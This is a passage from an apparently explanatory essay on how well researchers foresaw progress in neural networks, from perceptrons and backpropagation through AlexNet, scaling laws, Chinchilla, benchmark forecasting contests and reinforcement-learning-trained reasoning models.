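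Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. The reply was fair, but Block did not yet have a better design to show.

The field was already declining before the book that is usually said to have killed it. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had turned to other work by the mid-1960s, a group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped when its funding ran out in 1966, and Rosenblatt was already failing to raise money for a large project. Papert (1988) wrote ironically that the standard version of the history gave him a role in "a romantic story". Olazaran argues that the dispute ended because one side gathered more allies and resources, and that its technical superiority was a result of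 winning, not the cause. Widrow's own account in Olazaran's thesis suggests a simpler explanation, that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers at once. Still, the failure of a few small groups over about a decade was weak evidence that nobody could do it.

### Backpropagation and the lean years

A unit with a sharp threshold is either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no clue about which direction would help. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly instead. Calculus then gives the effect of every weight on the error. If a weight $w$ feeds a hidden unit with output $h$, which in turn feeds the final output $y$, then the error $E$ changes with $w$ at the rate

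$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

The computer works out the factors for the last layer first and reuses them for earlier layers, so one backward pass covers the whole network.

In a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto traced a linear version of backpropagation to control theorists in the late 1960s, about when Minsky and Papert were finishing their book. He credits Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis with the first proper version. David Rumelhart, Ronald Williams and Hinton, who were among the people best placed to judge the method, found it again in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton went back to it in 1985, and their 1986 paper made it famous.

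The method wasn't guaranteed to find the best weights, so it didn't provide the theorem that Minsky and Papert had asked for. But it worked on some real tasks. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a network by Yann LeCun at Bell Labs at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so it can detect a shape wherever it appears.

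Training worked poorly with larger pictures and deeper networks. One reason is that each additional layer multiplies the correction by another factor, as the formula above shows. The smooth curve then in common use has a slope of at most 1/4. With weights of about 1, the correction therefore shrinks at least fourfold per layer, or about a thousandfold over five layers, so the early layers hardly learned.

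By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines to neural networks. A support vector machine runs each example through a large set of fixed features and trains a single layer of weights on top, choosing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Hinton describes the method as a revival of the perceptron with a clever trick added. Support vector machines needed less expertise than neural networks, gave repeatable results and had a better mathematical theory behind them.

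In 1995, two Bell Labs researchers who disagreed about neural networks put their bets in writing. Larry Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of support vector machines, bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost. Vapnik's bet is a rare forecast with a specific method, a date and a clear test. In 2005 it may have looked close to right, because few of his colleagues still took the networks seriously.

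In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says that computers in the 1990s were thousands of times too slow for neural networks and that labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small. He was not a neutral judge, but later events support his claim. In 1995, though, a bad method and a good method with a thousandth of the compute it needed would both have produced poor results.

### What an observer could have known

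In 2006 an observer still had little evidence about which methods would work. Late that year the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use graphics chips for other calculations, and investors were dismayed. Fei-Fei Li had built one of the standard collections of labelled pictures, which held about 9,000 images.

By 2009 both of the missing ingredients existed. Li's ImageNet eventually had 14 million labelled images. A mentor had told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and a conference accepted her 2009 paper only as a poster. That year Hinton's group trained a speech-recognition network on Nvidia chips, and he was surprised by how well it did. By his own later account, he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one and was refused. He gave this specific, public advice three years before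 the result that proved it right.

The evidence in 2011 was stronger but mixed. In 2010, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had shown that a large, plain network trained on a graphics chip misread only 0.35% of the handwritten digits in a standard test. In 2011 their convolutional networks won a contest in recognising German traffic signs, with about half the error rate of the human volunteers. But digits and signs are simple shapes, and these images were already cropped and centred. Li had turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest with 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs. Support vector machines won it in both 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result.

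That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. Nobody had entered a deep network in the contest, so its results couldn't show how well one would do.

Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, a highly respected computer vision researcher, gave a survey lecture that shows how an expert saw the field before the outcome was known. In *Challenges in Visual Recognition*, Malik (2011) listed convolutional networks among several ways to classify pictures, alongside support vector machines and decision trees. He gave error rates on handwritten digits of 0.4% to 0.8% for convolutional networks, 0.8% for decision trees and 0.6% for a method that matched outlines. By those figures, the networks were competitive but had no clear lead. He called a support vector machine that used hand-designed counts of edge directions "a good building block" for finding objects in photographs.

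In late 2011, someone who knew both Malik's figures and the traffic-sign result could reasonably have estimated a 20% to 50% chance that a neural network would win ImageNet within two years.

### The 2012 contest

Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the 2012 contest. A program could offer five labels for each picture and made an error if none was correct. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives AlexNet 16.4% error and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, 26.2%. (AlexNet's more famous figure of 15.3% comes from entries trained with extra data.) The 2010 winner's error was 28.2%, so two years of work on the established methods had cut error by about 2 points, and AlexNet cut it by nearly 10 more at once.

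AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s. Understanding AI compares the 60,000 adjustable numbers in a 1998 LeCun network with AlexNet's 60 million. That thousandfold increase over 14 years is a doubling about every 17 months, roughly the pace at which chips had been improving. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in under a week on two graphics cards.

Li recalled in her memoir that most of her colleagues had regarded the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Malik, who later counted himself among the sceptics, remembered telling Hinton that he would have to win on the real photographs that vision researchers used. Even after AlexNet had done so, people at the announcement in Florence asked whether other groups could repeat the result and whether it would carry over to harder tasks, such as finding each object in a picture. Experiments answered both questions within about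 two years. An Oxford group's error rate fell from 27.0% in 2012 to 7.3% in 2014, when it used a deep network and finished just behind the winner's 6.7%. The best entry in 2015 had an error rate of 3.57%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), compared with about 5% for a trained person.

One of the contest's goals, according to ImageNet (2012), was to "let promising techniques emerge via competition", and in this case that worked. The experts had not predicted the winning method, but many adopted it quickly after a fair test on a task they cared about.

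### The advocates' other predictions

Hinton kept working on neural networks through the lean years, as did LeCun, Schmidhuber and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. In 2006, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov wrote in *Science* that it had been obvious since the 1980s that backpropagation would work very well in one type of deep network, given fast enough computers, large enough datasets and good enough starting weights. They said all three conditions were now met. Their claim that this had long been obvious seems inconsistent with Hinton having dropped the method in 1981.

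To get good starting weights, they trained the network one layer at a time without labels. The first layer learned to represent pictures so that it could reconstruct them. The second layer did the same with the first layer's output, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusted all the layers together, using labelled examples. Many advocates believed that this pretraining was the breakthrough and that deep networks would remain untrainable without it.

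Layer-by-layer pretraining turned out to be unnecessary for image recognition. Cireşan's 2010 digit network did not use it, and neither did AlexNet, although Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in their 2012 paper that they expected it to help. Much simpler changes kept the corrections from shrinking as they passed back through the layers, such as better-scaled random starting weights and a unit whose slope is exactly 1 whenever it is on. Within a few years, researchers had largely stopped using layer-by-layer pretraining for labelled photographs.

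Today's language models also begin by learning from unlabelled data, which supports the claim that such data would matter. It doesn't support the claim that Hinton's procedure was the right way to use it, because these models train all their layers at once with ordinary backpropagation. Before 2012, few people would have thought it necessary to separate these two claims.

Hinton's later idea, capsule networks, was less successful and never replaced the standard designs. Many convolutional networks use pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position. In 2014 Hinton said that pooling was a big mistake and that it was a disaster that it worked so well. He wanted groups of units, called capsules, that would each represent a part of an object along with its position and angle. A capsule for a face would switch on when the capsules for a nose and a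 mouth predicted the same position for the face. In 2017 he, Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst got excellent results with capsules on handwritten digits, but on a standard set of small colour photographs they reported 10.6% error, compared with about 3% for the best conventional networks.

Capsules might still do so. A supporter can say that they suit today's chips badly and need more compute than anyone has given them. The same defence of backpropagation in the 1990s turned out to be correct. But unless the supporter says how much compute would be enough, no failure can show that the defence is wrong.

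### Foresight or survivorship

The argument that neural networks' success was foreseeable and the field ignored it is most convincing for 2009 to 2012, when the data and the chips were both available and the decisive experiment took a week on two gaming cards. It is much less convincing for the decades before. Researchers who chose support vector machines in 1998, for example, chose what worked better on the computers they had.

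The other reading is that many groups each persisted with a favourite, and one of them was bound to be right. Malik's lecture, given before the result, lists four broad approaches to recognising objects and several rival methods under just one of them. Capable people backed each one, in some cases for decades. If matching flexible outlines had won in 2012, its advocates would now look as prescient as the neural network researchers do.

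Understanding AI credits the boom to "three visionaries", Hinton, Li and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. But it also reports that Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet, and that Huang wasn't specifically thinking about AI when he created CUDA. Li and Huang both succeeded with unpopular projects, but neither project was based on a forecast that neural networks would succeed.

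LeCun and Hinton deserve more credit than the survivorship objection implies, because they gave their reasons in advance and some proved correct. LeCun had built networks that reused the same weights across a picture, and AlexNet did the same. Two of Hinton's three conditions, faster computers and more data, had indeed been missing. With his third, he identified a real problem but was wrong about how to fix it. Cireşan and colleagues, who were less famous, came closest to the method that eventually worked, since they had combined large convolutional networks, graphics chips and plain backpropagation by 2011.

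How much the advocates foresaw depends on how specifically one describes the method. Several correctly predicted years ahead that neural networks with many layers would work, but as late as 2010 many of the same people wrongly believed that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining. A researcher could have used the broader forecast to choose a field and decide which chips to buy, but not to identify the techniques that mattered. A list of those techniques made in 2009 would probably have had pretraining at the top.

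## Scaling laws and the bet on larger models

AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012 with a design close to LeCun's from the 1990s, made about a thousand times larger. Some researchers expected networks to keep improving, perhaps all the way to AGI, if they were made still bigger and trained on more data with more compute. This is the scaling hypothesis. If it is true, researchers already have the method and mainly need the money, so it is about as strong a claim to know in advance what will work as anyone has made in AI. Some of its supporters also made numerical forecasts, which we can check.

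### Early claims that compute would be enough

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run about 100 trillion instructions per second to match a human brain. He judged that a program needs about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina, and the brain is about 100,000 times larger. Extending the trend in chip prices, he expected a machine of that speed to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He explained AI's lack of progress by arguing that powerful computers would exist long before AI researchers could afford them, because their owners would keep them for work such as physics simulations.

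Gwern Branwen treats this forecast as a great success in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote in 2020 and has edited since. Moravec did well on hardware. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,600 can do about 80 trillion FLOP per second, although a FLOP and an instruction aren't exactly equivalent. But his estimate covers running a finished program, and training one can take far more computation. OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train its 2020 language model GPT-3, which would have taken Moravec's machine about a century.

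His forecast was also vague about method. He expected progress to come through robots, whose abilities would rise from a lizard's to a mouse's, a monkey's and finally a person's. Instead, programs could write essays before robots could reliably clear a table.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) gave advice based on a similar view. He wrote that 70 years of AI research had shown that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers usually plan as if their compute were fixed, so they build human knowledge into their programs to get results soon. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes much cheaper, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake those programs. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

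Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory, replied six days later that convolutional networks depend on human insight, because their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture. He also pointed out that chips were no longer improving at the old rate. AlexNet fits both men's accounts, since it needed LeCun's design as well as the compute. Sutton's lesson gives researchers a reason to drop methods that can't use more compute, but it doesn't help them choose among the many that can.

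### The first measured laws

Fifteen months before Sutton's essay, a team at the Chinese company Baidu had published measurements of how much more data helps. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same datasets, using about 50 years of graphics-chip time. In all four fields they tried, the error followed a power law:

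$$\varepsilon(m) = \alpha m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, $\alpha$ sets the overall level of error, and $\beta$ is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. The last column below is calculated from $\beta$, assuming the law continues to hold.

| Task | Measured $\beta$ | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | −0.309 | 9 times |
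| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translating German into English | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 39,000 times |

Most earlier theory predicted a $\beta$ of −0.5 or −1, meaning that two to four times as much data would halve the error. In experiments, error fell far more slowly as data was added, especially for language, but the pattern was regular enough to use for planning.

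Hestness and colleagues also found that a better architecture lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network (an older architecture that reads text one word at a time) had almost the same $\beta$ on language. The team considered more data and compute a lower-risk investment than the search for new architectures, which they said depends on "unreliable epiphany". They also suggested testing new designs on small datasets, since the relative gains should carry over to large ones, but this advice fails for methods whose advantage appears only at scale.

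### OpenAI's 2020 laws and GPT-3

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in seven has a loss of $\ln 7$, or about 1.95. No model can reach zero, because text is never fully predictable.

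Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss of transformers depends on size, data and compute. For size, with plenty of data, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $N_c$ is a constant they fitted to the results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. The shape of the network hardly mattered. They could change the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

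They also wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They advised that a company with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data.

That May, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Its loss was close to the predicted curve. It could also pick up a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

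In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that this supported a strong version of the hypothesis, in which larger networks, given an architecture that works at any size, will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that becomes the easiest way to predict varied data. A model first learns spelling and grammar. The errors that remain increasingly involve facts and reasoning, so a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand roughly what they understand. Gwern admits that this argument did not convince him before GPT-3. The argument shows what a model with a low enough loss could do, but gives no reason to think that a practical model would reach that loss.

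He also thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked with more compute, and that the transformer's main advantage was efficiency. If so, many designs are workable for anyone with enough compute, even if nearly everyone picks the most efficient one.

Gwern admits that he was highly sceptical of the hypothesis in 2004 and that he expected the gains to fade at around 100 billion parameters. He knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale they did. His essay names a few early believers in scaling, including Moravec, Schmidhuber and Sutskever, but he drew up that list after the result, so it has the same survivorship problem as the history of neural networks. OpenAI has a stronger claim to foresight, because its staff published their scaling curve in January and the company paid for a far larger model.

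Gwern's forecast of how other organisations would respond to GPT-3 was wrong. He thought it unlikely that many would change their approach, let alone start an arms race, but by 2023 several of the largest technology companies were in one.

### What the sceptics said at the time

According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's 2022 follow-up, the usual reaction to GPT-3 in May 2020 was disappointment. Critics thought it absurd to train a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. This account comes from an opponent of the critics, but their criticism was reasonable given the published scores. Gwern himself had written that nothing in the standard benchmark results would lead a reader to expect what GPT-3 could write.

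In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published short stories for GPT-3 to continue. In one, somebody adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. Their examples showed real failures of GPT-3, but couldn't show which ones would persist in a larger model.

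Yann LeCun made a more testable claim in a January 2022 interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this, and that no model trained only on text would ever learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Language models were answering such questions correctly just over a year later.

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Marcus argued that scaling laws are only observations, which might stop holding, and that the quantities they track don't measure comprehension. He expected progress to require combining neural networks with symbolic methods. The title, read as a forecast that progress would soon stall, was proved wrong within months. His doubts that size alone would be enough have held up better. Language models still state falsehoods with confidence, and companies have added much besides size, including training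 on people's ratings of answers and access to search engines and calculators.

### The Chinchilla correction

Nineteen days after Marcus's essay appeared, DeepMind published a paper showing that the largest language models were badly proportioned. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. They fitted this formula to the results:

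$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is again the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last term is the penalty for limited data. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

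DeepMind had already built Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The team then trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter as many parameters, on more than four times as much data. The formula gives the losses below for the two models, with small differences from rounding.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
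| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ FLOP. For each token, the model uses two FLOP per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. By this estimate, training took $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla. With Gopher's compute, a 70-billion-parameter model could train on 1.2 trillion tokens and would have a predicted loss of 1.944, well below Gopher's.

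Chinchilla has a lower loss than Gopher, despite being smaller, because Gopher was already so large that adding parameters would barely have reduced its loss. Cutting the parameters to a quarter adds only 0.031 to the loss, while the extra data removes 0.088. On these figures, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

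That last comparison depends on the exact fit. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, recovered the data from the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The new fit gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model is still better, but by less than half as much as before. Under this fit, an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would have a lower loss than Chinchilla.

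The models performed as Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on most of the tests given to both. The team recommended increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, so that each grows about threefold when compute grows tenfold. This means roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher and fewer than two for GPT-3.

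The 2020 advice was therefore right that more compute would lower the loss, but wrong about how to use it. Companies that put most of their compute into model size wasted a lot of it. According to DeepMind's published fit, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with about 30% of Gopher's compute.

A careful reader could have found warnings in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the Baidu team had found the opposite pattern, with the best model size growing more slowly than the data. They also found that their own equations eventually contradicted each other. If a company kept scaling as they advised, the loss predicted from its compute would fall below the lowest loss their data law allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and said that the laws must break down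 at or before that point. Gopher's training run used nearly that much compute.

Experts also disagreed about the cause of the error. Hoffmann and colleagues partly blamed the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is during training. The earlier team had lowered it on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. In 2024, Porian and colleagues reproduced both sets of results and found that the schedule wasn't essential to explaining the gap between them. They traced the gap to how the 2020 team had counted compute in the network's last layer, a slow start to training that suited small models poorly, and settings that needed tuning separately for each model size. Sorting this out took four years, even though the question concerned only two numbers for a single architecture.

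The recommended ratio has since become somewhat less important. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users also pays to run the model, so it may prefer a smaller one trained for much longer. In 2024, Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

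### GPT-4's loss and GPT-4's abilities

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, contains one of the most impressive forecasts in the field. Shortly after training began, its staff fitted a curve of the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to the losses of smaller models, where $C$ is compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. None of the smaller models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code fell almost exactly on the curve. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI about when it made the forecast, and the company didn't publish how much compute it had used.

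Before OpenAI made this forecast, it had settled on a method that behaved regularly at every size. A company can use this kind of extrapolation to predict how much a method it already has will improve with more compute, but not to judge a method it hasn't tried.

Abilities are harder to predict than loss. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, a larger unit. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. Nobody would have known from that drop that the larger model could learn tasks from its prompt. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide large changes in what models can do. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a projection made soon after GPT-3 appeared, had to extend the trend in benchmark scores separately, using the results of eight models,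 because the scaling laws for loss don't predict those scores.

Part of the difficulty comes from how people score tests. If a model has to get ten steps right, with an independent chance $p$ of success at each, it solves the whole problem with probability $p^{10}$. That is 11% when $p$ is 0.8, 60% when $p$ is 0.95 and 90% when $p$ is 0.99, so steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden leap. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent leaps in language models disappear under a more gradual measure. But users usually care whether the whole answer is right. Forecasters also still have to know how many steps a task needs and how fast the model is improving at them.

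OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on some programming problems fairly well from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It also reported that extrapolation failed on a test in which models judge whether a gamble was wise given the odds, after being told how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones more often judged by the outcome, much as people do under hindsight bias. A straight line through their scores would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse, but it got nearly every question right.

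### The MATH forecasting contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. Forecasters on the site Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score on each benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They competed for prize money, so they had a reason to take care. Their forecasts were also recorded and dated, so nobody has to rely on memory of what they predicted.

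One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions that require a written answer. The best score at the time was about 7%. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected about 52% in 2025, and Steinhardt had remarked in 2021 that even this seemed surprisingly bold.

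The forecasters also underestimated scores on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues note that 73 forecasters had predicted an average of 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023, and Chinchilla had passed both by March 2022. The results on MATH and MMLU were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* adds that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

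Minerva's score depended on additions that a simple extrapolation of size would have missed. Google started with a language model of 540 billion parameters and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The model wrote out its reasoning step by step, solved each problem many times, and submitted its most common answer. With a single attempt at each problem, it scored 33.6%. When Steinhardt and his colleagues introduced MATH in 2021, they had warned that larger models alone would be an impractical way to reach high scores if the trends continued, and that new algorithms would probably be necessary. It was sensible to make the warning conditional on those trends, but the additions Google needed were fairly simple.

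A reader commenting on Steinhardt's review suggested that past jumps on other benchmarks would have been a better starting point for forecasts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. Forecasters who had collected such cases would have given more weight to a jump on MATH, although the reader admitted to making this point after seeing the result.

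A year later, forecasters overestimated progress instead, apparently because the earlier surprise had led them to expect another. In Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the final median forecast for the next deadline was 76.3%, and the result was 69.6%.

### Extrapolation in 2025 and 2026

Leading companies now publish little about the size, data or loss of their largest models, so outsiders can't test the pretraining laws as Hoffmann's team did. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. Members of the team later said that its loss had continued to follow the scaling laws, but many users found it only modestly better than much cheaper models. In November 2025, a leader of Google's Gemini project credited much of Gemini 3's improvement to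 better pretraining and rejected the idea that scaling was over. Both companies were describing their own products. Sutskever, an early believer in scaling, said the same month that the field was returning to an age of research because adding compute to existing methods would no longer be enough.

Companies now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In October 2025 Khatri and colleagues reported experiments that had used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-chip time to find out whether its results are predictable. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

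$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R$ is the success rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. The team used the early part of a run to predict the results of training for 100,000 chip-hours, with good accuracy. This is encouraging for planners, though the extrapolation covers a far smaller range than the ten-thousandfold one for GPT-4. The ceiling also differed between training recipes, so a company that accurately extrapolates the results of its recipe may still have chosen a recipe that levels off too low.

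Forecasts of benchmark scores have improved since the MATH contest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with the results at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Score at the time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
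| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on the rest. FrontierMath was a little easier to forecast than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Even so, the forecasters expected large jumps and were mostly right.

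Some forecasts for 2026 were again too low. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's mid-January predictions, including one on the length of software task that AI systems could complete half the time. By early March, that forecast already looked clearly too conservative. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she also reconsidered her prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, though she found that case less clear-cut than she had first thought.

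Nobody has a settled explanation for why the loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls this a fundamental open question, eight years after the Baidu measurements. Kaplan and colleagues had hoped for a theory that would explain scaling laws the way the physics of molecules explains the laws of heat. With such a theory, researchers might be able to predict which changes of method would make the curve steeper, and where the curve for the present method will flatten, instead of having to train the models to find out.

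## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

In September 2024, OpenAI achieved a large gain in mathematics by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason at length before answering. Other companies matched the result within months. Researchers had publicly discussed how to build such a model for the previous two years, so their papers and newsletters record what they expected to work.

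### How the training works

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often thousands of words, before it answers. To train one on mathematics, developers start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times without being shown how to solve it, and the attempts differ because it picks each token partly at random. A simple program checks only the final answer of each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network so that the tokens in successful attempts become more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

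The Chinese company DeepSeek scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, give this formula for the relative reward $A_i$ of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when $2^{10}$ is divided by 7, and the model makes four attempts:

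| Working | Answer | Reward | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates 1,024 and subtracts 146 × 7 = 1,022 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Mistakes $2^{10}$ for 2 × 10 = 20 | 6 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Calculates 1,024, then slips in the division | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Rounds 1,024 to 1,000 | 6 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets 0.75/0.43, or 1.73. If three of the four attempts had been correct, each would have got only 0.58. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all four attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem.

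The third attempt went wrong only at the end, but training makes all of its steps less likely, including the correct ones. An attempt that reached 2 by a lucky guess would get the full reward. Over millions of attempts these errors tend to average out, because sound steps appear more often in successes than in failures. The reward is still a crude signal, and much of the research before 2024 tried to improve on it.

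The method also needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, because a weak model gets almost no training signal from hard problems, however long the training lasts. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is $1 - (1-p)^{16}$, which is 93% when $p$ is 15.6% but 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%.

### Three routes that looked promising

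One idea was to use a second network, called a process reward model, to score each step of the reasoning for correctness, so that a late mistake doesn't count against the correct steps before it. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using school word problems. Both methods produced about the same share of correct answers, but with feedback on steps, far fewer of those answers came from faulty reasoning.

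The best-known result is in OpenAI's 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 solution steps as right or wrong, and OpenAI trained a step-scoring model on the labels. Another model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of a set of MATH benchmark problems. Picking the solution with the best step scores gave the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored whole solutions and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. Lightman (2023), one of the researchers, presented the approach in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* as a remedy for the logical mistakes that even the best models regularly made.

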